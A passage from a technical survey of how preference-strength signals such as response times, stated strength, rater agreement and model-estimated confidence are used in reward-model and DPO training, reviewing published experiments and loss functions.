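$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+1}=\sigma(s_1),$$

which is the Bradley–Terry probability. A developer can therefore put any comparison without a strength signal in a group of its own and train on both kinds of data together. The anchor also keeps the direction of each preference in the loss, since a negative score gap would place a comparison below zero.

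The comparisons in a group usually come from different prompts. If the ranking is right, it shows which prompts have a larger gap between the two answers. Binary labels comparing answers to the same prompt cannot show this.

### Which results used real people

| Task | Strength signal | Source of the signal | Result compared with Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pairs | Decision time | Simulation | Equal performance with 61–83% of the data |
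| MultiPref | Time spent on the pair | Human raters | 47.2% against 52.6% |
| MultiPref | "Clear" or "slight" preference | Human raters | 53.2% against 52.6% |
| MultiPref | Agreement among four raters | Human raters | 55.6% against 52.6% |
| Simulated robots and driving | Difference in true reward | Simulation | Higher final reward in three of four tasks, often within the margin of error |

The percentages for MultiPref are scores on RewardBench 2, a public test for reward models, averaged over 30 training runs.

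The synthetic experiments were small, with 50 training comparisons per run. The researchers built in the link between time and strength and gave each of five groups its own speed. With all the data, the method raised accuracy by 1.4 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on how they simulated the choices. The correlation between true and learned gap sizes rose from 0.50–0.53 to 0.56–0.68. When the researchers ranked all five groups together, the correlation fell to 0.33–0.42, so ignoring differences in speed was worse than ignoring time.

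On MultiPref, raters' recorded times were no more useful than random numbers, which scored 47.7%. This was a poor test of decision speed, because the recorded time included rating several qualities and writing justifications. For the typical rater, recorded time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length, but across the whole dataset its correlation with agreement was only −0.05. A better test would record the choice before asking anything else.

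Using the strength that raters stated gave a gain of 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The strength labels had only two levels, and a third of the comparisons couldn't be paired with one of a different strength from the same rater, so they contributed only a binary preference label.

Agreement between raters worked best, but it is expensive and still uses the rating scale. The agreement score adds up the votes for one answer, counting a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, then subtracts the votes for the other answer and divides by four. If all four raters slightly prefer A, the score is 0.5, and if they all clearly prefer A, it is 1. The method matched the Bradley–Terry baseline with about 30% fewer pairs, but it needed four labels per pair instead of one, or about 280 labels for every 100 in the baseline. A fairer comparison would give the baseline 280 different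 pairs with one label each.

The ranking step seems to account for some of the gain. When the researchers trained a Bradley–Terry model to predict probabilities based on the same agreement scores, its RewardBench 2 score rose by only 0.5 points, which was not significant. But rankings are sensitive to bad signals. When the researchers shuffled the strengths of half the comparisons, the full method did worse than Bradley–Terry. Rankings of only two comparisons were much less affected.

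### Response times in a divided group

Response times could also help find the average utility in a group whose members disagree, which is impossible from binary labels alone. In the evenly split populations from the discussion of distortion, 20% of raters strongly prefer one answer and 80% slightly prefer the other. With β = 5, the threshold $h$ is 2.5. If the 20% prefer A, people who choose A take 4.7 units of time on average, and people who choose B take 6.1. If the 20% prefer B, the two times are reversed, and if everybody is indifferent, both are 6.25. The votes are the same in all three cases, but the times differ, so the cases can be told apart even with one anonymous choice from each person.

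Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to estimate the average utility gap. They count each choice of A as a positive number and each choice of B as a negative one, and give faster choices more weight. For very fast choices the weight is close to $h/t$, where $t$ is the time taken, just as speed is distance divided by time. They prove that the average of these numbers approaches the true average gap as the data grow, whatever the mix of preferences. If utility is linear in an answer's features, the distortion falls to 1 in the limit, which means nothing is lost.

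The proof requires all raters to have the same threshold, because otherwise a hasty rater looks like one with strong preferences. This corresponds to the usual assumption that all raters have the same β, but here it also affects how the developer interprets response times. The developer can infer the threshold from how rare extremely fast choices are. In real labelling work, however, the fastest choices may come from people who clicked without reading. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for reading time and differing thresholds in an appendix.

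Echenique and colleagues tested their method on real people's choices between a smaller payment the same day and a larger one up to a year later. They compared estimates from anonymous choices with the average of 98 participants' preferences, each estimated from that participant's own choices. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity to this average was about 0.994 using choices alone and about 0.998 using response times as well, which correspond to errors in direction of roughly 6 and 4 degrees. The improvement is small because the ordinary method was already close. Participants also had almost nothing to read, so the result is weak evidence about pairs of long AI answers. Echenique and colleagues still urge developers to record response times, since doing so costs almost nothing.

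### Asking which preference is stronger

A developer can also ask raters directly which of their preferences is stronger, rather than infer the order from response times. The rater sees two preferences, A over B and C over D, and says which is stronger. The pairs can come from different prompts. In the example of the drug dose and the birthday poem, one such answer would show which model is better, provided the rater considers the stakes.

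With enough of these judgments, the developer can recover the answers' utilities as well as their order. Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, an ordering of differences determines utilities except for the choice of zero and unit. The developer can therefore set the worst answer's utility to 0 and the best answer's to 1. If the preference for the best answer over another answer, M, is exactly as strong as the preference for M over the worst, M must have a utility of 0.5. Repeating this between M and either end gives 0.25 and 0.75, and so on, as finely as needed.

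A rater can use the same steps to compare a large gap on one prompt with a small gap on another. Suppose avoiding a medical error is worth 100 and a style improvement is worth 0.2. Halving the medical gap nine times gives 0.195, which the rater could compare with the style improvement. Each halving, however, requires an answer of exactly the right quality. The theorem assumes that such answers exist, but a typical dataset has two answers per prompt. In practice the developer gets a partial order of the gaps and relies on the reward model for the rest.

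Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, use such comparisons to set margins. Their loss for a reward model is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta_{\text{strong}}-\Delta_{\text{weak}}\big),$$

where $\Delta_{\text{strong}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{weak}}$ are the model's current score gaps for the stronger and weaker preference. If the gap for the weaker one is 1, the gap for the stronger one has to exceed 1 before the loss falls below 0.69. Training treats $\Delta_{\text{weak}}$ as a fixed number. Otherwise it could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Chittepu and colleagues apply the loss to DPO and keep the margin between 0 and 10 to prevent it from running away.

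Their experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models score the answers. They inferred which preferences were stronger from differences in those scores, so no human compared preferences. About 60,000 preferences allow 1.8 billion comparisons, of which they used 120,000. A Llama-3.2-3B model trained on randomly chosen comparisons beat ordinary DPO 62.4% of the time, as judged by a reward model. One trained with the actual score differences as margins won 61.3% of the time, and the difference between the two results is within the margin of error.

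Chittepu and colleagues also tried making every preference equally represented as the stronger member of a comparison. This raised accuracy at predicting preferences from 71% to 80% but lowered the win rate to 57.8%. The model classified more weak preferences correctly but fewer strong ones, and they suspect this made its answers worse.

In a further test, GPT-4.1-mini judged which preferences were stronger in a sample of 5,000. The model trained on these judgments won 65% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while the model that used score differences as margins won 58%. The first model's overall score on RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2, was slightly below that of ordinary DPO (73.5 against 73.9).

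Much of the advantage in win rate may come from longer training, because in these tests the new method trained on twice as many examples as the others. Chittepu and colleagues varied the number of examples in an experiment with 7,500 preferences. With 7,500 random comparisons, the win rate was 57%, below the 60% for score differences, but it rose to 71% with 15,000 comparisons and 77% with 30,000. With equal training, the model's score gaps still correlated better with the true differences when it trained on comparisons (0.24, compared with 0.19).

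These results don't show whether people can answer such questions reliably. Chittepu and colleagues cite research in which people judged the sentiment of words and phrases more reliably by picking the best and worst of a set than by rating each one. Deciding which of two preferences is stronger is harder, because the rater has to read two prompts and four answers, then compare two differences.

### Strength estimated by models

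Developers can also estimate strength with models instead of asking raters. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (January 2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic labels in different random orders. They measured a preference's strength by the average gap between the two answers' scores across the ten models. They used the spread of the ten gaps as a separate sign of how consistently the models judged a pair. The spread was largest for the strongest preferences and for the labels that the models most firmly contradicted.

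For about a quarter of the pairs, the average was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though they had been trained on the rater's label. To check the measure, the Fudan group had GPT-4 judge other pairs. GPT-4's choice matched the human label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest estimated strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

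The group then used the average gaps as margins, which improved the reward model's accuracy. Correcting suspicious labels seems to have mattered more. Reward models trained only on the fifth of the data with the lowest estimates did worse than guessing, but reversing the labels made that data useful. With margins alone, the reward model still overfitted the errors in its training data, and its accuracy fluctuated on the validation sets that used GPT-4's labels. Its accuracy was more stable when the group also reversed or softened the suspicious labels.

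Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use a small language model in a similar way. The small model learns from 30% of the human labels and then labels the other 70% itself. Each new label gets a weight in the larger model's training loss,

$$C=2\big(\sigma(\Delta)-0.5\big),$$

where Δ is the small model's score gap. The weight is 0 for a gap of 0, 0.46 for a gap of 1 and 0.91 for a gap of 3.

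A 14-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on a small model's labels, weighted by confidence, beat its pre-training-run version on 75.6% of prompts, averaged over three datasets and judged by separate reward models. An earlier method by Tao and Li reached 74.8%. That method weights all the small model's labels equally, but it also trains the small model differently, so the weighting may not explain the difference. Training on human labels for the same pairs gave 73.7%. In another comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the confidence-weighted labels averaged 70.6%, against 65.1% for one trained on all the human labels. Each figure comes from a single run. The main comparisons also don't include human labels weighted by the same confidence scores, so they don't show whether the small model's labels helped or only the weighting did.

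### Does this recycle the binary labels?

Both methods estimate preference strength from binary labels, so they add no information about how strongly raters feel. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem therefore applies to both unchanged. Two developers who disagree only about whether doses or poems matter more would get the same estimated strengths, apart from random variation. Both methods may also produce high confidence about a spelling mistake, for the same reason that raters are highly confident about one.

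Reusing the labels can still make training better. A single label may be a mistake, and a model trained on thousands of similar pairs can detect that it doesn't fit the pattern. This is the easiest explanation for the Fudan results, since the biggest problems came from labels that disagreed with the ensemble's predictions. Afzali and colleagues' small model agreed with the human label on only 63 to 69% of Anthropic's pairs, so it makes sense to give its low-confidence predictions less weight, even if confidence is unrelated to strength of preference.

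Treating unusual labels as errors is a problem when raters have different tastes. If a few blind users badly need a format that everyone else finds slightly clumsy, their labels will look like mistakes. The method from Wang and colleagues at Fudan would reverse some of them, and a small model would confidently predict the majority's preference. The method would then remove the strong minority preferences that a developer interested in average utility most needs to find.

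The objection does not apply to response times, agreement or comparisons between preferences, because each adds information that the binary labels lack. GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts also add information, but it comes from that model's training and may not match how strongly the raters themselves prefer an answer.

A developer could test any of these estimates against prices. Whitfill and Slocum ran a similar test, using held-out prices to evaluate a reward model trained on binary labels. Four hundred priced pairs would be enough to measure the correlation between an ensemble's estimates and the prices to within about 0.1.

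## Experiments with strength labels in reward models

An estimate of preference strength, whether from a rater or a model, affects the reward model only if the training loss uses it. Developers have tried four ways of including it in the loss, and the same label has quite different effects in each.

### Four loss functions

Write Δ for the reward model's score gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, so that the plain Bradley–Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. Let m be the strength label, coded for example as 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A developer can

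- subtract m as a margin, which gives $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$
- multiply the loss by m, which gives the scaled loss, $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$
- turn m into a target probability $p$, which gives the soft-label loss, $-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$
- model the categories themselves, for example with $P(\text{label at least } k)=\sigma(\Delta-c_k)$, where training also finds the cutoffs $c_k$.

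In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues compare the plain, margin and scaled losses on pairs that a rater called "much better" (m = 3). The table also includes a soft label with a target of 95% and shows each label's push, the rate at which the loss falls as the gap widens.

| Loss | Loss at a correct gap of 3 | Push | Loss at a wrong gap of −3 | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.049 | 0.05 | 3.049 | 0.95 |
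| Margin | 0.693 | 0.50 | 6.002 | 1.00 |
| Scaled | 0.146 | 0.14 | 9.146 | 2.86 |
| Soft label | 0.199 | 0.00 | 2.899 | 0.90 |

With a margin, the gradient from a label is still half its maximum when the reward model already scores the preferred answer 3 points higher. The margin has little effect when the model ranks the answers wrongly, because the gradient from a single label can't exceed 1. The scaled loss, by contrast, has almost no gradient once the ranking is clearly right, but three times the gradient of the plain loss when the ranking is wrong.

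Wang and colleagues object that the margin loss is still 2.13 when the model scores the right answer 1 point higher than the wrong one, and suggest that such a high loss could move the model away from correct predictions. Within that pair, the loss always pushes the right answer's score up relative to the wrong one's, so any harm would have to come through the effect on other pairs.

The difference matters most when raters disagree. In the 60–40 example, 60% of raters call A "slightly better" (m = 1) and 40% call B "much better" (m = 3). The plain loss is lowest when A scores 0.41 points above B. With margins, the best gap is almost the same, 0.40, because a "much better" label has only slightly more effect on the scores than a "slightly better" one. The scaled loss counts each label as m votes, so B gets 1.2 votes per rater to A's 0.6 and scores 0.69 points higher. A developer who wants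 a minority's strong preference to carry extra weight would need the scaled loss or soft labels, and would have to accept that "much better" is worth three times "slightly better" for every rater.

Margins have a larger effect when raters agree. Neither loss then limits the gap, so the result depends on when training stops. If it stops when all labels are widening their pairs' gaps at about the same rate, a "much better" pair has a gap 2 points wider than a "slightly better" pair under the margin loss, and about 1.1 points wider (the logarithm of 3) under the scaled loss. This applies to the dangerous dose and the poor poem, since hardly anyone disputes which answer is better in either pair.

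Soft labels set a target for the gap between two answers' reward scores. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example probabilities for four levels of strength, which correspond to gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. If the gap exceeds its target, the loss pushes it back down. But the developer chose those probabilities, and different ones would give different gaps.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* calls all three adjustments ad hoc because none comes from a model of how people assign labels. It proposes ordinal regression, an established statistical method that learns its parameters from the data. If training sets the cutoff between "slightly better" and "better" at a gap of 1, a "slightly better" label is most probable at a gap of 0.5, halfway between 0 and 1. The label is therefore also evidence that the gap isn't large.

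Binary labels cannot distinguish a gap of 1 with noise 1 from a gap of 5 with noise 5, but an ordinal model of the strength categories could if it let the noise vary by prompt. With a cutoff of 2.5, raters would say "much better" 18% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second. This works only if "much better" means the same thing on every prompt, which it doesn't under guidelines like NVIDIA's, where any correct answer is "much better" than an incorrect one.

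### Margins at Meta

Meta introduced the margin loss in 2023 and tested it on its helpfulness reward model for Llama 2. The small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four levels of strength, and the large ones 3, 2, 1 and 0. *Llama 2* reports how often the model agreed with raters on held-out pairs:

| Rater's label | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
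| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better/ unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

An overall gain of half a point is close to the smallest the test could detect, even if the test set had 14,000 pairs (1,000 from each of 14 weekly batches), and Meta gave no error bars. The gain is largest for the clearest preferences, at 1.3 to 1.6 points. Meta argued that accuracy on distinct answers matters most for improving the chat model.

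The margins also pushed scores towards the extremes until they formed two clusters, and larger margins made the split stronger. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change in the distribution of rewards. A reward model with scores split this way may agree with raters slightly more often but be worse at measuring how much better one good answer is than another.

As Meta's models improved, raters were increasingly choosing between two good answers, so the share of pairs labelled "significantly better" fell and the share labelled "negligibly better/ unsure" rose sharply. The labels therefore provided less information for setting margins in later batches.

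Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* cites "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures. This is a weaker claim than saying strength labels are useless. It would also fit *ResponseRank*'s argument that a large enough set of binary choices reveals much of the strength by itself.

Meta still asked raters for four levels of strength, however, and used them to filter its training data. It trained only on pairs labelled "significantly better" or "better" and treated the two alike, which is the same as a scaled loss with weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The filter also meant that a margin could make little difference, since the two remaining levels had differed by only a third of a point under the small margins. Meta did not report testing the filter and the margin separately, so the diminishing improvements may partly reflect the filter.

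For some Llama 3 pairs, a rater edited the preferred answer to improve it, and Meta ranked the edited version above both originals. Such edits give the reward model another comparison without anyone having to judge the strength of a preference.

Few other developers describe what they do. Apple reports in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) that it trained its reward model with a preference loss and "single-sided grading as regularization", meaning that marks for individual answers help constrain the scores. Apple also measured how often its graders agreed, since it relied on the reward model's accuracy for text prompts. Lambert says the most common practice is to reduce ratings to a chosen and a rejected answer, and that using strength has improved some models but "has not converged as a standard practice".

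### The scaled loss at NVIDIA

NVIDIA ran the most direct comparison in 2024, when Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a reward model on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, using the plain, margin and scaled losses. They tested it on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks in four categories. Each task requires the reward model to score a known better answer above a worse one. The second row gives the results when they started from a model already trained to predict raters' helpfulness marks.

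| Starting point | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Model trained on helpfulness marks | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss outscored the plain loss both times, by 1.2 and 1.0 points. When training started from Llama, the scaled loss raised the score on hard chat tasks from 80.3 to 83.5 and on safety from 90.5 to 93.2, but lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 96.0.

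The team's method of choosing models makes these differences less certain. For each loss, they tried three learning rates, and for each run they scored the last checkpoint and the three with the lowest validation loss on RewardBench itself. They reported only the best result, so every figure is the highest of up to a dozen test scores. All three losses had the same advantage, but the highest of several noisy scores depends partly on luck, and sampling error alone is roughly half a point per score.

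NVIDIA later gave up on RewardBench. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues call it no longer relevant for the strongest reward models, partly because formatting quirks give away the better answer to maths problems and some of the "correct" choices come from GPT-4.

The experiment also compared training on comparisons with training on marks. A model trained only to predict each answer's helpfulness mark scored 93.0, about the same as the 92.7 for the scaled loss starting from Llama. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of the data matters less than whether training uses all the information in it. Further training the helpfulness model on comparisons made by raters raised its score to 93.7, but using comparisons inferred from the differences between marks gave no improvement, with a score of 92.9.

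For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA used the scaled loss from the start because of these results, without repeating the comparison. The dataset is more than four times as large, with 40,476 pairs. Reward models based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored up to 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two newer tests, but each of these scores came from a model trained on only part of the data:

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
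|---|---|---|
| English subsets (general, science, code) | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Multilingual subset | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |

Training on both parts together gave a worse model on both tests than training on either part alone. Wang and colleagues relate this to style, since the model trained on the English part favours long answers much more than the other model does. Scaling the loss by strength may also have contributed. Different companies supplied the raters for the two parts, and the English raters gave stronger labels, so each of their pairs would have had more influence on average. Scaling the loss this way gives more weight to raters who tend to choose stronger labels. Dividing the labels by each company's average strength would have been an easy way to check for this effect.

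### Soft labels and the theory of less variance

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give a mathematical reason for preferring graded labels. They use the soft-label loss and make one assumption, which they call the wisdom of the crowd. If the label is a number Z between 0 and 1, then its average over raters must equal the share of the population that prefers answer A:

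$$\mathbb{E}[Z\mid x,\text{A},\text{B}]=P(\text{A preferred to B}).$$

Suppose 80% of people prefer A. A binary label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.8 and its variance is 0.16. If raters can also record a tie, as 0.5, they might choose the tie 40% of the time and A 60% of the time. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. Three of these labels estimate the 80% figure as precisely as eight binary ones.

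The soft-label loss is linear in the label Z, so with unlimited data only the average label matters, and graded and binary labels lead to the same reward model. With limited data, graded labels contain less noise to fit. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, Rademacher complexity is never higher with graded labels than with binary ones. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a better guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data. The theorem also covers DPO, but it does not give the size of the improvement.

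If raters are a random sample of the population and report their own choice, the assumption holds automatically for binary labels but generally fails for graded ones. For example, if 80% of people slightly prefer A, 20% slightly prefer B, and the developer codes these labels as 0.75 and 0.25, the average label is 0.65, although 80% prefer A.

Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer. This turns the label into a forecast of agreement. Raters who follow the instruction should give nearly the same label to a spelling mistake and to dangerous medical advice, because almost everyone would reject both. The theory is a good argument for collecting more precise estimates of choice rates, but Whitfill and Slocum showed that choice rates are insufficient.

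The researchers simulated graded labels instead of collecting them from people. A 27-billion-parameter reward model estimated the probability that each answer was better, for pairs from a public dataset of 80,000. The researchers used those probabilities to draw labels with two, three or five levels, in a way that satisfied their assumption, and trained two small models on the labels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

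| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a tie option. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for Llama and nothing for Gemma. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, all four kinds of label gave accuracies within about half a point of each other.

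These gains are much larger than those at Meta and NVIDIA, but the labels were also much better than any rater's. They came from a model that ranked first on RewardBench at the time, so finer labels contained more of what it had learned. The binary labels were sampled at random using that model's probabilities, which made them noisy by design. The results confirm the mathematics but don't show that people can supply such labels.

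A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of pairs at 32,768. When Liu and colleagues replaced a quarter of the pairs with ties, accuracy on held-out pairs rose by just over 1 point for both models. On RewardBench, Gemma improved from 83.2% to 84.9% and Llama hardly changed. Even with 75% ties, neither model lost more than 1 point on either test. Training collapsed when every pair was a tie, because giving every answer the same score fits such data perfectly. The result is useful to developers such as OpenAI and NVIDIA, which paid for judgments of near-equal pairs and then discarded them.

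Liu and colleagues also considered modelling ties as a category with its own cutoff. They rejected this because a reward model doesn't have to predict how often raters will call a tie, and because a cutoff is one more thing to tune. *Beyond Binary Preferences* argues instead for estimating all the cutoffs from the data. Soft labels are simpler if the developer trusts the numbers attached to them, such as 75% for "slightly better", but estimating is safer if nobody knows what raters mean by the labels.

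### Quality levels for single answers

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), published in February, puts the categories in the reward model's output. The model gives each answer a probability for every mark from 1 to 9, read from the language model's own probabilities for those digits. The chance that A beats B is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{9}p_A(s)\sum_{t<s}p_B(t),$$

which adds up all the combinations in which A has the higher mark. Training on binary labels raises this chance for the preferred answer.

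This method adds labels that rate single answers as good, normal or bad, and training shifts each answer's probability towards scores of 7 to 9, 4 to 6 or 1 to 3 respectively. No one states how strongly they prefer an answer, but a pair labelled good and bad clearly has a larger gap than one labelled good and normal. The labels also fix where scores lie across prompts, which comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't do.

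For general data, an AI model assigned most of the levels and people made simple corrections. The effect was mixed. With a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a test with verifiable answers but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The researchers suspect that errors in the AI's labels caused the losses.

They had people label role-play data more carefully, and the levels helped consistently on that data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,000 role-play examples, both alone and combined with an equal amount of general preference data that had no quality levels. They call one baseline a margin model, but it multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10, so it is a scaled loss with steeper weights than NVIDIA's. The table gives accuracy on pairs of role-play answers.

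| Method | Role-play data only | General data added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 70.4% | 73.8% |
| Scaled loss (1, 3 or 10) | 71.0% | 75.3% |
| Marks from 1 to 9, no levels | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| Marks from 1 to 9, with levels | 72.1% | 75.8% |

This experiment comes closest to comparing strength labels with other uses of the same money. Doubling the data with ordinary pairs raised the plain model's accuracy by 3.4 points, while the scaled loss raised it by 0.6 and the levels raised the marks model's accuracy by 0.8. But extra pairs cost far more than extra labels on the same pairs. If recording strength takes up to 10% longer, as Whitfill and Slocum's raters estimated for prices, the money spent on it would buy about 10% more pairs. At 3.4 points per doubling, those pairs would add about 0.5 points, roughly the same as the scaled loss. On these rough figures, neither use of the money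 is clearly better.

### Better knowledge of strength, or less noise?

A scaled loss can help even if raters' strength labels contain no information about how much better an answer is, because slight preferences are more often mistakes and a developer should trust them less. In the theory of juries, the best weight for a juror's vote is the logarithm of the odds that it is right. By that rule, NVIDIA's weights of 1, 2 and 3 are the best ones if "slightly better" labels are right two times out of three, "better" labels four times out of five and "much better" labels eight times out of nine.

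Wang and colleagues give both explanations, saying that the scaled loss makes the model learn more from answers that differ greatly and that it is more robust to errors, which are more common among slight preferences. Their test of data cleaning suggests that errors matter a good deal. With the scaled loss, keeping the 10% of pairs on which raters disagreed most lowered the RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7, a drop as large as the gain from the scaled loss itself. Also using all the raters' labels, instead of the three most similar, lowered the score to 92.3.

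Meta's results for Llama 2 also fit this explanation. Without a margin, the Llama 2 reward model agreed with raters on 54.5% of the pairs they called "negligibly better / unsure", barely better than chance. Llama 3's filter removed such pairs and did not distinguish the remaining pairs by strength.

Other methods get similar benefits without asking raters for strength. *ResponseRank* describes Ada-Pref, which learns a separate weight for each pair during training and gives ambiguous pairs less influence. Chittepu and colleagues describe Reward Difference Optimization, which weights pairs by the score gaps of a reward model. Wang and colleagues at Fudan found that the margins from their ensemble slightly helped the reward model separate similar answers, while soft labels did not.

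A few controls would separate the explanations, but the main comparisons left them out:

| Study | Source of strength | Shuffled or random strengths | Plain loss without weak pairs | More binary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | Raters | No | No | No |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Raters | No | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Larger reward model | No | No | No |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Quality levels from people and AI | No | No | Yes, from other subjects |
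| *ResponseRank* | Raters, among others | Yes | No | No |

Only *ResponseRank* used random strengths as a control, but its small gain from raters' stated strength could easily be due to chance. Meta may have run some of these controls before Llama 3, but it published none.

Even with all the controls, the usual tests could not show whether a reward model has learned strength. RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench check only whether the better of two answers to the same prompt gets the higher score. A model could double the score gaps between answers about poems and halve those between answers about drug doses, and its results on these tests would stay the same. The main theoretical argument for graded labels is that they add information about which prompts matter more in training, and accuracy tests don't measure whether a model has learned this.

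NVIDIA's later results show that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of how well a language model performs after training with it. Wang and colleagues used three reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on Arena Hard, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. Before this training, Llama scored 62.4.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Arena Hard after training |
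|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| Earlier model from HelpSteer2 | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

The multilingual reward model was the most accurate on RM-Bench but produced the weakest language model. The AI judge may favor long answers, as the English model does, which would explain part of the difference. Still, a 1-point gain in accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the resulting language model. In HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA compared language models trained with versions of the plain, margin and scaled losses adapted for DPO, which needs no separate reward model. It did not use its plain and margin reward models for reinforcement learning, so the experiments don't show how the choice of loss affects that step.

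A better test would use only pairs where all raters agree which answer is better, so that errors have little effect. The developer would train one reward model with the real strength labels and another with the same labels shuffled among the pairs, then check which model's score gaps better predict new raters' prices on unseen prompts. If the two did equally well, the gains so far would probably have come from giving noisy pairs less weight. A developer could then get the same gains by asking more raters about fewer pairs or, as Meta did, by dropping pairs with weak preferences.

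## Experiments that train the language model directly on graded preferences

Because a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to the language model trained with it, it is more useful to train a language model on graded labels and look at the answers it writes. Most such experiments use DPO, where the score gap between the preferred and the rejected answer depends only on the language model's own probabilities:

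$$\Delta=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}.$$

With λ = 0.1, a gap of 1 means that training has multiplied the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's by about 22,000. Such factors are less dramatic than they sound, because whole answers have tiny probabilities. A label that changes the target for Δ therefore changes the language model directly, without a reward model.

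### Offsets, soft targets and regression

Plain DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which ignores strength. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset $o$ that grows with the difference in quality between the answers:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-o).$$

This method, ODPO, applies the margin loss from reward modelling to DPO. The derivation adds random noise to both answers' scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the preferred answer still scores higher by more than the offset $o$.

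*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO; Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) uses a soft label instead. It turns the strength $m$ into a target probability $p=\sigma(\gamma m)$, where $\gamma$ sets how quickly the target approaches certainty as $m$ grows. It then minimises $-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, as in reward modelling.

Whitfill and Slocum drop the logistic function. Their cardinal DPO fits the gap directly to the price $w$ that a rater put on the improvement:

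$$(\Delta-w)^2.$$

The table compares the four losses. The last column uses the earlier 60–40 example, in which 60% of raters call A better by 1 and 40% call B better by 3.

| Method | Best gap for a single label | Best gap for the divided group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | No limit | 0.41 in favour of A |
| Offset, with $o=m$ | No limit | 0.40 in favour of A |
| Soft target, with γ = 1 | $m$ | 0.17 in favour of B |
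| Regression, with $w=m$ | $m$ | 0.60 in favour of B |

Regression gives the average of the stated gaps, so it picks the answer with the higher average utility if the raters' numbers share a unit.

For a single label, the soft-target and regression losses are lowest at the same gap, but they behave differently when the gap is large. If the target is 2 and the current gap is 0, the soft-target loss falls at a rate of 0.38 as the gap widens. If the target is 4 and the current gap is 2, the rate is only 0.10, because the logistic curve has nearly flattened. The squared loss falls at a rate of 4 in both cases. Regression therefore preserves differences among strong preferences that soft targets mostly lose, but a rater who types 100 instead of 10 can also do much more damage than with soft targets.

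### Tests of offsets and soft targets

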